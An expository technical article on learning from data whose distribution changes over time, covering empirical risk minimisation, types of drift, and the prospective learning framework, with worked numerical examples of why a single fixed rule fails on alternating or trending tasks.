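# Machine learning in environments that change predictably: why standard methods fail and what adaptive agents need

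## Learning from past data and the ways the world can change

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from old messages what junk mail looks like, and a shop's ordering system learns from old sales how much to buy. Both then apply what they learned to new cases. The standard theory of why this works assumes that the new cases come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the old ones. Often they don't, because tastes change, sensors wear out, or new laws take effect. Some of these changes follow a pattern that is already present in the past data, such as a weekly or seasonal cycle, but most standard methods don't use it.

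### Rules, errors and the lowest possible error

The basic vocabulary comes from statistical learning theory, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) explains for newcomers. An *input* $x$ is the information the system receives, and a *label* $y$ is the correct answer for it. A *rule* $f$, also called a classifier, hypothesis or predictor, assigns a predicted label $f(x)$ to every input. A *loss* $\ell$ measures how bad each prediction is; the simplest is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

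The theory supposes that some probability distribution $P$ generates the pairs of inputs and labels. The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss under $P$:

$$R(f) = E[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

With the simple loss, this is the share of cases the rule gets wrong in the long run.

Even the best rule may have a risk above zero. Suppose a system guesses people's sex from their height, and 60% of those who are 1.70 metres tall are men. The best guess at that height is "man", which is wrong 40% of the time. A rule that picks the more likely label for every input is the Bayes classifier, and its risk, the *Bayes risk*, is the lowest expected error any predictor could reach with the information available. More information, such as the date, can lower this risk.

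Nobody can compute $R(f)$ directly, because nobody knows $P$. What a learner does have is $n$ past examples. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) takes a set $F$ of candidate rules and chooses the one with the lowest average loss on those examples:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

For example, suppose an ice-cream kiosk owner has recorded the noon temperature on five days and whether the stock sold out on each. Three candidate rules predict a sell-out at or above 15, 20 and 25 degrees, respectively.

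| Noon temperature | Sold out? | "15° or more" | "20° or more" | "25° or more" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14° | no | no | no | no |
| 17° | no | yes (wrong) | no | no |
| 21° | yes | yes | yes | no (wrong) |
| 24° | yes | yes | yes | no (wrong) |
| 26° | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) |
| **Average loss** | | 2/5 = 0.4 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

ERM picks "20° or more". Its average loss on the sample, the *empirical risk*, is 0.2. Its true risk could be quite different.

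The choice of candidate rules matters a great deal. A rule that memorises the five days and answers "no" to every other temperature has an empirical risk of zero, but its answers for those other temperatures don't depend on the data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf construct such a memorising rule whose true risk is one half, the same as guessing.

### Why the method works when the source stays fixed

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) if every example comes from the same $P$, independently of the others. If we fix a single rule before looking at the data, the law of large numbers implies that its average loss on an IID sample approaches its true risk as the sample size $n$ grows. For losses between 0 and 1, the probability that the average loss and the true risk differ by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2n\epsilon^2)$.

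ERM does not fix its rule beforehand, however. It picks the rule that did best on this very sample, and that rule may simply have been lucky. The remedy is to require that the sample average lie close to the true risk for all candidates at once, a property called *uniform convergence*. With $m$ candidates, the probability that even one of the averages is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

$$2m\exp(-2n\epsilon^2)$$

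For the kiosk's three rules and a tolerance of 0.1, five days of data give a bound of about 5.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. With 300 days, the bound falls below 1.5%. In the remaining 98.5% of cases, the chosen rule's true risk is less than 0.1 above its sample average. That average is no higher than the best candidate's sample average, which is less than 0.1 above the best candidate's true risk. The chosen rule's true risk is therefore within 0.2 of the best candidate's.

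This is a small instance of the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, which dates back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. A learning problem is PAC-learnable if some method, given enough examples, returns a rule whose risk is within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the best candidate's ("approximately"), with any chosen probability short of certainty ("probably"). The set of candidates can be infinite if it is not too flexible. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the candidates can give every possible combination of yes and no. Temperature thresholds have a VC dimension of one, since no threshold labels a cooler day "yes" and a warmer one "no". *Find a witness or shatter* (2023) restates the central theorem, which has its roots in a 1971 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. For yes-or-no labels, a set of rules is PAC-learnable exactly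 when its VC dimension is finite, and ERM is then good enough to learn it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls this a "wysiwyg" ("what you see is what you get") guarantee, because a rule's error on the training examples is roughly its error on new ones.

The inequalities compare the sample average with the expected loss under the distribution that produced the sample. They apply to future data only because we assume those data come from the same distribution. If future data come from a different distribution $Q$, the inequalities still hold, but they don't bound the errors that users will meet. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the expected loss under the old distribution. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state the assumption openly, noting that the standard setting has no "time" parameter and that the order of the examples carries no information. De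 Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, call the IID assumption "neither testable nor believed to be true in practice". Calling it untestable is a little strong, since anyone can check whether last month's data resemble last year's, though no one can yet check next year's.

### What changes: inputs, label frequencies, or the link between them

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the process that produced the training data and the process that produces the data encountered after deployment. *Drift* is distribution shift that happens over time. Whether a shift harms a rule depends on which part of the distribution changes.

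In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the relation of label to input, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on sunny days. Rain and snow produce unfamiliar pictures, but what counts as a car stays the same. The Bayes classifier depends only on $P(y \mid x)$, so this kind of shift leaves the best rule unchanged. A rule that falls short of the best can still make more errors after the shift, as *Shift Happens* (2021) notes. For example, if very hot days keep customers at home, the kiosk's "20° or more" rule will fail constantly in a summer full of 26-degree days, even though customers respond to heat just as they did before.

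*Label shift* is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. The standard example, used in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, is diagnosing a disease as its prevalence changes. Suppose 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a fever. At a prevalence of 5%, 40 sick people and 95 healthy people in every thousand have a fever, so "healthy" is the better guess for a patient with a fever. At 10%, the counts are 80 and 90, so the better guess is still "healthy". At 30%, they are 240 and 70, and the better guess becomes "sick". A small enough label shift can therefore leave the best rule unchanged.

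*Concept shift* is a change in $P(y \mid x)$ itself. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, point to tax law: after a reform, the same taxpayer with the same accounts may no longer count as compliant. Here the best rule usually has to change, though not always. If the likelier label at some input drops from 90% to 60%, it is still the likelier label, and the best rule survives with four times the error. (By this definition the diagnosis example involves a change in $P(y \mid x)$ too. The labels "label shift" and "concept shift" differ in what they assume stays fixed, and the literature does not use them consistently.)

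Concept shift is also the hardest to notice. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of every cat being renamed "dog" overnight and every dog "cat". The pictures stay the same, so the change can't be detected from the inputs alone. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) reaches the usual conclusion that a system can only cope by learning again, perhaps from newly labelled examples. That is true of arbitrary changes, but if the names swapped every Monday, a system that had learned the schedule could use the date to choose the right name without learning again.

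### How a change unfolds in time

A single jump replaces one state of affairs with another. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses the pandemic's effect on shopping as its example. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes a drift as having a start point and an end point, which coincide when the drift is abrupt. Past data contain no earlier instance of a one-off jump, so they offer little help in predicting it. The jump may still be foreseeable from other knowledge, as when a legislature publishes a tax reform a year ahead.

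Gradual drift is slower, as when the lens of a traffic camera wears and its images get a little worse each month. Researchers on drift often call continuous change like this "incremental" and reserve "gradual" for a transition in which old and new conditions coexist and the new ones supply a growing share of the data. For forecasting, it matters more whether the change keeps a direction. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) studies an artificial case in which the task moves along a straight line at a constant speed. The task never repeats, but a learner that detects the trend can extend it.

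Some changes repeat in cycles. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraud patterns that surge around Black Friday every year. A careless check for drift can miss such a cycle. Webb and colleagues distinguish the *magnitude* of a drift, which is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, from its *path length*, which is the total distance covered on the way. Over one full cycle the magnitude is zero, however long the path. A recommender trained in December may therefore still be offering Christmas products in March, even though a comparison of this December with last December shows no drift.

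Other systems switch at random among a few recurring states. One experiment in *Prospective Learning and Control* (De Silva, 2026) includes pairs of tasks in which the current task continues at each step with probability 0.8. Predicting that the current task will continue is right 80% of the time for the next step, but little better than chance for a distant step. Recurrence alone therefore does not make a change predictable over long horizons, and the common definition of recurrent drift requires only that an old state reappear after some time, without specifying when.

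Finally, people may change the data on purpose. Spammers study what a filter blocks and write messages unlike anything it has seen. They can abandon any pattern the filter comes to rely on. A rule can also provoke change without an adversary. In another example from Dive into Deep Learning, a lender finds that applicants who wear Oxford shoes repay their loans and begins to favour them, and soon every applicant wears Oxfords.

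*Predictable change* here means change that follows a pattern, so that we can use past data to forecast later data better than chance. Cycles and steady trends are the clearest cases, but random switching also counts over short horizons.

### Tracking and anticipation

An office canteen sells 100 lunches each weekday and 40 each weekend day. One cook prepares as many lunches as the canteen sold the day before, which leaves 60 too many every Saturday and 60 too few every Monday. This is *tracking*, which means updating a rule after a change appears in new data. A second cook prepares as many as the canteen sold on the same day of the previous week and makes no mistakes once a full week is on record. This is *anticipation*, which means changing a rule or an action before the change appears, based on a learned pattern. More data will not close the gap between the two cooks, and after ten years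 the first will still be wrong twice a week.

Anticipating a pattern can make errors last longer when the pattern breaks. Suppose half the office staff leave on a Wednesday and weekday sales fall to 50. The first cook is wrong that day and right on Thursday. The second keeps preparing 100 lunches on Thursday, Friday, Monday and Tuesday, because this cook has to correct the record for each weekday separately.

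*Prospective Learning* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) shows the same lag in a learning algorithm. Two classification tasks with opposite labels alternated every 500 steps, and the learner used online gradient descent, which adjusts its rule slightly after each example. Its error rose sharply at every switch, then fell slowly as it unlearned the previous task. The regular schedule did not help it. De Silva compares this with reversal-learning experiments on animals, in which the rewarded and unrewarded stimuli trade places. An animal can notice the swap after a few unrewarded choices, or it can learn to expect it.

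### Where the question comes from

Several fields studied changing data before this question had its own name. Research on concept drift was under way by the mid-1990s (Webb and colleagues cite Widmer and Kubat's work of 1996) and has focused mainly on detecting change in a stream of data and adapting to it. Domain adaptation usually considers two distributions, a source with plenty of data and a target where the rule has to work, and tries to correct for the difference between them. Online learning makes no assumptions about how the data are generated and allows an adversary to choose them. It typically judges a learner by its *regret*, the gap between the learner's total loss and that of the best single rule in hindsight. This standard is demanding when some fixed rule does well, but when none does, a learner can have no regret and still be wrong half the time.

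The prospective learning programme began with a 2022 paper in which the Future Learning Collective conjectured that, on some sequences of tasks, any learner that assumes the future will repeat the past will fail, while one that models how the tasks evolve can succeed. In 2024 De Silva and colleagues modelled the data as a stochastic process, a random sequence whose distribution may depend on time and on what came before, and proved results about which learners succeed on it. Bai and colleagues applied the approach to decision trees and to a simulated search for food. *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* (2025) covers agents that act as well as predict, and De Silva's doctoral thesis of May 2026 gathers most of this work. Much of the research comes from one group of collaborators around Joshua Vogelstein at Johns Hopkins University and Pratik Chaudhari at the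 University of Pennsylvania.

De Silva argues that the older approaches are all retrospective. Continual learning, for instance, adapts to a new task after it arrives, and meta-learning, which trains a system to pick up new tasks quickly, treats their order as meaningless. This seems a fair description of those methods, but it would be too sweeping for statistics in general. Forecasters have long modelled seasons and trends, and De Silva names probabilistic forecasting as the field closest to the programme. The programme's contribution is to bring time into the theory of when learning succeeds. The 2024 experiments used synthetic data and standard image collections on schedules the researchers had designed, and De Silva and colleagues wrote that real applications in which their methods would beat ordinary learning had yet to emerge.

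## Why a single fixed rule fails when the right answer depends on time

ERM returns a single rule, and its users apply that rule to every later case, whether the case comes up next week or in ten years. Such a *time-agnostic rule* gives the same answer to the same input at every future time. A *time-indexed rule* takes the time as well as the input, so its answer to the same input can change. The argument against time-agnostic rules is short:

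1. The best rule at some future times differs from the best rule at others.
2. The learner outputs one time-agnostic rule for all future times.
3. Therefore that rule makes avoidable errors at some of those times, and more data can't remove them.

The conclusion requires two conditions beyond the two premises. First, the differences must keep recurring, because a mismatch that lasts only a week has no effect on an average over an endless future. Second, the same input must need different answers at different times, with nothing in the input to show which rule is currently best. If a traffic camera's pictures show snow on the ground in winter, for example, a single fixed rule can give winter answers whenever there is snow in the picture, so the argument doesn't apply.

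The relevant measure is *prospective risk*, the expected average error over the whole future, given the data seen so far. When two tasks alternate forever, each takes up half of that future, so a fixed rule's prospective risk is the average of its risks on the two tasks.

### Two tasks with opposite labels

De Silva and colleagues (2024) prove this with a small example. The input is either −1 or +1, equally often. On odd steps the usual label is 1 for input −1 and 0 for input +1, and on even steps it is the reverse. Each label differs from the usual one with probability $\theta$, the label noise, which is below one half. Only four fixed rules are possible, and with $\theta = 0.1$ their errors are as follows.

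| Rule | Error on odd steps | Error on even steps | Prospective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at −1, 0 at +1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0 at −1, 1 at +1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First rule on odd steps, second on even steps | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The tie between the fixed rules is no accident. Take any input and any answer to it. If the answer is wrong with probability $p$ on odd steps, it is wrong with probability $1-p$ on even steps, because the labels have swapped. The two errors add up to 1 at every input, so the two risks of any fixed rule $g$ also add up to 1:

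$$\frac{R_1(g) + R_2(g)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

This proof holds for any number of inputs and covers every fixed rule, including a neural network of any size, on any pair of alternating tasks that have the same inputs and opposite labels. Tossing a coin does as well as any fixed rule on these tasks. The alternating rule errs only when the label is noisy, so its risk is $\theta$, which is also the Bayes risk.

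More data does not help. After a million steps, ERM's estimated error rates for the four fixed rules are very close to their true long-run values, but all four of those values are 0.5. ERM therefore picks whichever rule happens to be slightly ahead in the sample.

Reweighting the data doesn't help either. De Silva considers a learner that faces the same two tasks in alternating blocks of 20 steps and can give one task's data more weight than the other's. The extra weight improves the rule's performance on that task but worsens it by the same amount on the other. De Silva concludes that a single rule is "the wrong kind of object" for this problem.

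### Tasks that disagree on only some inputs

Tasks with opposite labels for every input are an extreme case. The second example in the 2024 paper has three equally common inputs, −1, 0 and +1. The usual label is always 0 for input −1 and always 1 for input +1, but for input 0 it is 0 on odd steps and 1 on even steps. The noise is the same as before.

A fixed rule can give the right answer at the two stable inputs, where it is then wrong with probability $\theta$. At the third input it is wrong half the time, whichever label it predicts. The best fixed rule therefore has a prospective risk of

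$$\frac{\theta + \theta + \frac{1}{2}}{3} = \frac{1}{6} + \frac{2\theta}{3}$$

With $\theta = 0.1$ this is 0.233, which is much better than the 0.5 of a coin toss. But a rule that switches its answer at 0 achieves the Bayes risk of 0.1, less than half as much.

The NeurIPS version of the 2024 paper and De Silva's thesis both give different figures, with a lower bound of 1/3 for fixed rules and a Bayes risk of zero. The 1/3 comes from adding the risks on the two tasks instead of averaging them, and the Bayes risk is zero only if there is no noise. The best fixed rule has a risk of $1/6 + 2\theta/3$, which is 1/6 without noise and below the printed bound for any $\theta$ below 1/4. The conclusion still holds after the correction, since this risk lies strictly between $\theta$ and one half whenever $\theta$ is below one half.

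Given enough data, a *strong* prospective learner gets arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk with probability arbitrarily close to 1. A *weak* one only has to beat chance by some fixed margin. The two examples above prove the paper's Proposition 1, that ERM over time-agnostic rules is not even a weak learner on some processes (the first example) and is weak but not strong on others (the second). In ordinary PAC learning with binary labels, strong and weak learnability are equivalent if the learner has to handle every possible distribution. Whether and when they are equivalent in prospective learning is an open question.

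The proposition states only that such processes exist. In other cases, how much a fixed rule loses depends on how clearly the tasks call for different answers. Suppose that two tasks alternate, and that at some input the label 1 has probability 0.9 under one task and 0.4 under the other. A rule that switches to the best answer for each task is wrong with probability 0.1 and 0.4, or 0.25 on average. The best fixed rule always answers 1 and is wrong with probability 0.1 and 0.6, or 0.35 on average. The difference of 0.1 is the distance from 0.4 to 0.5. In general, a fixed rule's extra error at an input is the smaller of the two probabilities' distances from 0.5 if the best answers differ, and zero if they agree. A fixed rule therefore adds substantial error only if the tasks have clear and opposite answers on inputs that come up often. Much real drift doesn't meet this condition, which may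 be one reason fixed rules do as well as they do.

### What learning algorithms do on alternating tasks

The Future Learning Collective's 2022 experiments show both kinds of failure. The task switched every 500 steps, and the error of online gradient descent spiked at each switch. The Collective also tested Follow-the-Leader, which reruns ERM at every step on all the data so far.

In the first run, the two classes formed round Gaussian clouds centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second task swapped their labels. Follow-the-Leader learned the first task and failed completely on the second. The Collective speculated that the model's weights were biased towards the first task. The order of the data is enough to explain such a bias. Because the data began with the first task, examples of the second never outnumber those of the first, and an average over the whole past never clearly favours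 the second task's rule.

In the second run, the second task had its clouds at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) instead. Follow-the-Leader now settled on a fixed rule that was reasonably good for both tasks but optimal for neither. Given the cloud positions, the best rule for either task alone divides the plane along a diagonal and is wrong 7.9% of the time. The best fixed rule for both tasks uses only the first coordinate, which tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other in both tasks. This rule is wrong 15.9% of the time, about twice as often. Gradient descent learned each task faster than in the first run, but its error still peaked at every switch.

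The 2024 paper repeated the comparison with a small neural network and opposite tasks that switched every 20 steps. It added Bayesian gradient descent, a method designed for data streams in which task changes are unannounced. None of the three methods reached a low prospective risk, and Follow-the-Leader did at least as well as the two online methods. However, the test puts online methods at somewhat of a disadvantage, because De Silva and colleagues computed prospective risk by freezing each method's current rule and applying it to all later steps. In practice an online method would keep updating, and the test doesn't measure how well it would adapt. The paper also plots the error at each step, and for many of the online methods the error spikes when the task switches.

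### Retraining on recent data

The usual practical answer to drift is to retrain often and to use recent data. How well this works depends on how quickly the new rule becomes usable compared with how long each state of affairs lasts. Suppose that two tasks with opposite labels alternate in blocks of $B$ steps, and that retraining takes $d$ steps after each switch to produce the right rule. Until then the old rule is wrong with probability $1-\theta$. The average error is

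$$\theta + (1 - 2\theta)\frac{d}{B}$$

With 10% noise, blocks of 500 steps and a delay of 50, the average error is 0.18, not far from the Bayes risk of 0.1. With blocks of 20 steps and a delay of 5, it rises to 0.3. If the task switches at every step, a rule that fits the latest step is always one task behind and has an error of 0.9, much worse than a coin toss.

Gradual drift causes a similar delay. Suppose we want to forecast a quantity whose mean rises by 0.01 per step, while single observations scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 1. The forecast is the average of the last $n$ observations. A short window leaves a lot of scatter in the average. A long one is out of date, because the average describes the middle of the window, which lies $(n+1)/2$ steps before the step we are forecasting. The expected squared error in the estimate of the mean is

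$$\frac{1}{n} + \bigl(0.005\,(n+1)\bigr)^2$$

Averaging the last 10 observations gives an error of 0.103, and averaging the last 100 gives 0.265. The best window is about 27 observations, with an error of about 0.057. No forecast can remove the scatter of single observations around the mean, which adds a variance of 1 to these errors. After a million steps the best window is still about 27, because older observations are too old to improve the average.

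They are useful for fitting a straight line, which follows the trend without lagging behind it. The squared error of the line's forecast for the next step is about $4/n$. With 27 points that comes to 0.16, nearly three times the error of the simple average, because the line has to estimate a slope as well as a level. The line needs about 73 points to beat the average. With 1,000 points its error is 0.004, and the error continues to fall as the record grows. So anticipating change helps only once there are enough data to learn the pattern, and with a short record the simple average is better.

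Forecasting further ahead is harder because the effect of any error in the slope grows with distance. When a line fitted to $n$ points forecasts $n$ steps ahead, its squared error is about $28/n$. With 1,000 points, the squared error 1,000 steps ahead is 0.028. By then the mean has risen by 10, so a 27-point average computed at the time of the forecast has a squared error of more than 100. The figures for the line assume that the trend is straight and continues.

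Much of the theory of learning under drift is about how best to use past data to choose a rule for one moment. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) gives a method for finding a rule whose expected loss under the test-time distribution is close to that of the best candidate. The method estimates the candidates' losses from the drifting data and then runs ERM once. An earlier method by Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), which the paper describes as optimal, needs a number of ERM runs that grows with the logarithm of the sample size. Methods of this kind still produce one rule for one moment, and that rule starts to become outdated as soon as it is in use.

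### When old data help and when they hurt

De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* that the same old data can help in small amounts and do harm in large ones. Choosing a window may therefore take more than judging whether old data are good enough to keep or bad enough to drop. In their simplest example, two classes of numbers follow Gaussian distributions with means −5 and 5 and a standard deviation of 10. The learner sets the threshold between the classes at the midpoint of the two class averages. It has 100 current examples and some from a shifted source, in which both means are 1.6 higher, and it doesn't know which examples are which.

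Adding shifted examples makes the threshold less variable, because it is estimated from more data, but also moves it away from its correct value of zero. The threshold's expected squared error is 1.00 with no shifted examples. It falls to 0.90 with 28, because the lower variability outweighs the shift away from zero, and rises to 1.47 with 200.

According to the paper, the best number of shifted examples is 28, but the benefit is tiny. The share of wrong classifications falls from 30.941% to 30.933%, or about one fewer mistake in 12,000 classifications, and then rises to 30.982% with 200 shifted examples. Even a perfect threshold would be wrong 30.85% of the time, so the threshold's position hardly matters here. The example proves that the effect exists and explains how it arises, but gives no reason to worry about the effect in practice.

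The experiments with neural networks do give such a reason. In one, a network had to tell birds from cats using 100 current pictures and up to 3,000 rotated ones. With small rotations, more pictures always helped. With rotations of 60 or 135 degrees, the error first fell and then rose, and it was higher with 2,000 rotated pictures than with a smaller number. The plotted errors range from 24% to 40%, so the differences are percentage points, not thousandths. Adding sketches of animals had a similar effect on a network that had to classify photographs. Data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training pictures), training on other pictures first and careful tuning did not stop the error from rising as the share of shifted data grew.

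The harm doesn't always appear. When the target was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, adding pictures of the same classes from another collection, ImageNet, kept reducing the error, though more slowly than adding more CIFAR-10 pictures did. The effect also tends to fade as current data become more plentiful, because there is less scatter for old data to reduce.

A learner that knows which examples come from the shifted source can do better by weighting them differently from the rest. In the Gaussian example, with the best weights, adding shifted data never increases the error. The same was true on several pairs of image tasks when the weights were tuned on held-out current data. The researchers regard this as a proof of concept, since real datasets rarely identify which examples are out of place. A dated record provides some of this information, because it includes each example's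 age. But age doesn't reliably indicate relevance when change is cyclical. For a shop in December, last December's sales may be more useful than October's. And even the best weights produce only a better fixed rule for one target, which doesn't help when two opposite targets alternate.

### Low regret against a poor standard

Standard online learning methods don't necessarily solve this problem, because their guarantees usually concern regret against the best fixed rule. In the example with opposite labels and 10% noise, the best fixed rule makes about 500 mistakes in 1,000 steps, and the alternating rule makes about 100. A learner that makes 500 mistakes has about zero regret against the best fixed rule but about 400 against the alternating rule. That gap grows by about 400 with every further 1,000 steps.

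Follow-the-Leader may not meet even the lower standard. De Silva and colleagues (2024) call it a no-regret algorithm, but that is true only for certain kinds of loss. Suppose there is no noise, the two tasks alternate at every step, and the algorithm breaks ties in favour of the more recent task. After the first step, the first task's rule leads, and it is wrong on the second step. That produces a tie, so the second task's rule takes over and is wrong on the third. The pattern repeats, so the algorithm is wrong at every step after the first, while either fixed rule is wrong only half the time.

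One can also measure regret against a richer set of rules. If that set includes the alternating rule, a guarantee of low regret implies an error close to 0.1. The value of a regret guarantee therefore depends on the rules it uses for comparison.

Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, measures regret against the best predictor at each moment, which is the most demanding comparison. In an environment that jumps at intervals, a single model's regret grows in proportion to time. Kruijssen assumes that past data contain no information about the direction or size of the next jump, and concludes that a single model can't avoid this regret, however it learns from the past. With alternating tasks, a fixed rule's regret grows in the same way, but it is avoidable because the next task can be predicted from past data. We therefore can't distinguish the two situations by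 the growth of regret alone.

### Is ERM itself to blame?

A defender of ERM can object that the fault in all these examples lies in the inputs and the set of candidate rules, which leave out a relevant variable, and not in the method. If we add whether each step is odd or even as an input, the problem with opposite labels becomes an ordinary classification problem. There are four combinations of step type and input, and each has the same usual label forever, so ERM learns the four labels and reaches the Bayes risk. The remedy in the 2024 paper also adds an input, in this case the time, and Bai and colleagues describe the resulting learner as a slightly modified form of ERM.

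A fixed rule can sometimes infer the current task from an input other than time. Suppose that the tasks alternate at every step and that the learner sees the correct label after each prediction. A fixed rule that takes the previous example as part of its input can work out which task probably applied then and assume that the other one applies now. With 10% noise, it identifies the task correctly 90% of the time, and its overall error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, far below 0.5. But it needs a fresh label at every step, so it can't be used now to predict a case a hundred steps away.

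The objection correctly diagnoses the examples, which De Silva likewise calls "failures of representation" and not of sample size. But the standard theory still does not cover ERM when time is among the inputs. Its usual guarantee concerns new cases from the same distribution as the sample, which would all have times from 1 to $t$. Every future case has a later time, so the rule will be applied to inputs that never occur in training.

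Suppose one rule alternates between the two answers forever, while another alternates until step $t$, the last step on record, and then always uses the answers for odd steps. Both rules make the same predictions on all the past data, so they have the same empirical risk and ERM cannot distinguish them. If the tasks keep alternating, the first rule has a prospective risk of 0.1 and the second has a prospective risk of 0.5. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because wherever the data ends, there is another rule that follows the pattern up to that point and departs from it just after.

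The odd-or-even input avoids this problem by replacing the time, which never repeats, with a label that does. Future cases then look like past ones again, and a standard guarantee applies. But the guarantee depends on the assumption, made by whoever chose the input, that nothing else about the time matters, so it no longer holds if the tasks stop alternating.

For this reason, the result that De Silva and colleagues (2024) prove for ERM over time-indexed rules requires average losses on past data to come close to the average loss over the whole future, for all candidates at once. In PAC learning, this follows from IID data and a candidate set that is not too flexible. When the process changes over time, it is an additional assumption about the process and the candidates together. The assumption fails if the candidate set at every stage includes a rule that breaks the pattern right after the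 last observation.

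## Which changes can be predicted

Whether past losses help predict future losses depends on the process that generates the data. For some processes they help for the whole future, for others only for the next few steps, and for others not at all. To distinguish these cases, we need a description of the data that includes time and a measure of how good the best possible forecast is.

### Data as a stochastic process

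The theory treats the data as a *stochastic process*, a random sequence $Z = (Z_1, Z_2, \dots)$ in which each $Z_t$ is an input and its label, $(X_t, Y_t)$. De Silva explains why a list of distributions, one for each time step, would not be enough. Suppose we get each day's label by tossing a fair coin that day, or we toss the coin once and use the result as the label for every day. Each day's label is heads with probability one half in both cases, so the two lists are identical. But with a single toss, the first label determines all later ones, whereas with daily tosses, even a long record of labels doesn't help predict the next.

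At time $t$ the learner has seen the data $z_{\le t}$ and commits itself to a time-indexed rule $h$, which contains a predictor $h_s$ for every future step $s$. Its loss is the average over the whole future:

$$L_t(h) = \limsup_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(h_{t+k}(X_{t+k}),\, Y_{t+k}\bigr)$$

The formula has a limit superior because the average may never settle. If a rule is right for 1 step, wrong for 2, right for 4, wrong for 8 and so on, its average error swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, and the limit superior is the higher figure. Prospective risk is the expected value of this loss given the data so far, and the *prospective Bayes risk* is the lowest prospective risk of any rule that uses only those data:

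$$R_t(h) = E[L_t(h) \mid z_{\le t}], \qquad R_t^* = \inf_h R_t(h)$$

Here the Bayes risk depends on what the learner has seen, whereas in the standard theory it is a fixed number. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether the labels alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 forever or are independent fair coin tosses. Before any labels arrive, the best rule is to predict the alternating sequence, which has an expected error of 1/4. If the first ten labels follow that sequence, the chance that they came from coin tosses is 1 in 1,025, and the Bayes risk is about 0.0005. If any label repeats the one before it, the labels must be coin tosses, and the Bayes risk is 1/2.

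Errors over any finite stretch don't affect an average over an infinite future, so a rule that fails every day for a century and then succeeds forever has an average loss of zero. De Silva and colleagues (2024) therefore also use a *discounted* loss, which gives the prediction $k$ steps ahead a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1, and the average distance ahead, under these weights, is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, or ten steps when $\gamma = 0.9$.

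### Strong and weak learnability

Someone who knew the process could work out a rule that comes as close as desired to the Bayes risk. A learner doesn't know the process, only perhaps that it belongs to some family. A family is *strongly prospectively learnable* if some learner does almost as well as the Bayes risk on every process in it, after a waiting time that is the same for all of them. In symbols, for every $\epsilon > 0$ and $\delta > 0$ there is a time $t'$ such that, for every process in the family and every $t > t'$,

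$$P[R_t(h) - R_t^* < \epsilon] \ge 1 - \delta$$

*Weak* learnability compares the learner with the risk of guessing at chance, $R_t^0$. It requires a fixed margin $\epsilon > 0$ such that for every $\delta > 0$ there is a time $t'$ after which, for every process in the family,

$$P[R_t^0 - R_t(h) > \epsilon] \ge 1 - \delta$$

Despite the names, strong learnability does not imply weak learnability. Fair coin tosses are strongly learnable because any guess achieves their Bayes risk of 1/2, but they are not weakly learnable because no guess beats chance. De Silva asks, as an open question, whether every weakly learnable family is also strongly learnable, given a rich enough set of rules.

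A low Bayes risk doesn't show that a change is predictable either. The benefit of anticipating change is the difference between the risk of the best time-agnostic rule and the Bayes risk. If every label is independently 1 with probability 0.2, the Bayes risk is 0.2 and always predicting 0 achieves it, so the benefit is zero. If the probability is 0.2 on odd steps and 0.8 on even steps, the Bayes risk is again 0.2, but every constant prediction has a risk of 0.5, as with any two opposite tasks that alternate, so the benefit is 0.3.

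De Silva and colleagues tested several learners on this cycle. One did not use the fact that the two probabilities add up to 1, and another did not use the fact that the distribution changes at every step. Both still approached the Bayes risk, but they needed more data than a learner that used both facts.

### A chain that usually switches

In a *Markov chain*, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. For example, a chain with states 0 and 1 might stay in its current state with probability 0.1 and switch with probability 0.9. The label is the state, and there is no other input.

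Let $q_k$ be the probability that the state $k$ steps from now is the same as today's. The chain can get there by being in today's state one step earlier and staying, or by being in the other state and switching:

$$q_k = 0.1\,q_{k-1} + 0.9\,(1 - q_{k-1}) = 0.9 - 0.8\,q_{k-1}$$

Since $q_0 = 1$, the solution is

$$q_k = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(-0.8)^k}{2}$$

This gives 0.1 for one step ahead, 0.82 for two and 0.244 for three. The best forecast is therefore the opposite of today's state for odd $k$ and today's state for even $k$. Its error is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{0.8^k}{2}$, which is 0.1 at one step, 0.18 at two, 0.45 at ten and 0.49 at twenty. Almost all of an infinite future lies beyond any fixed number of steps, so even the best forecast has an average error of 1/2, the same as random guessing.

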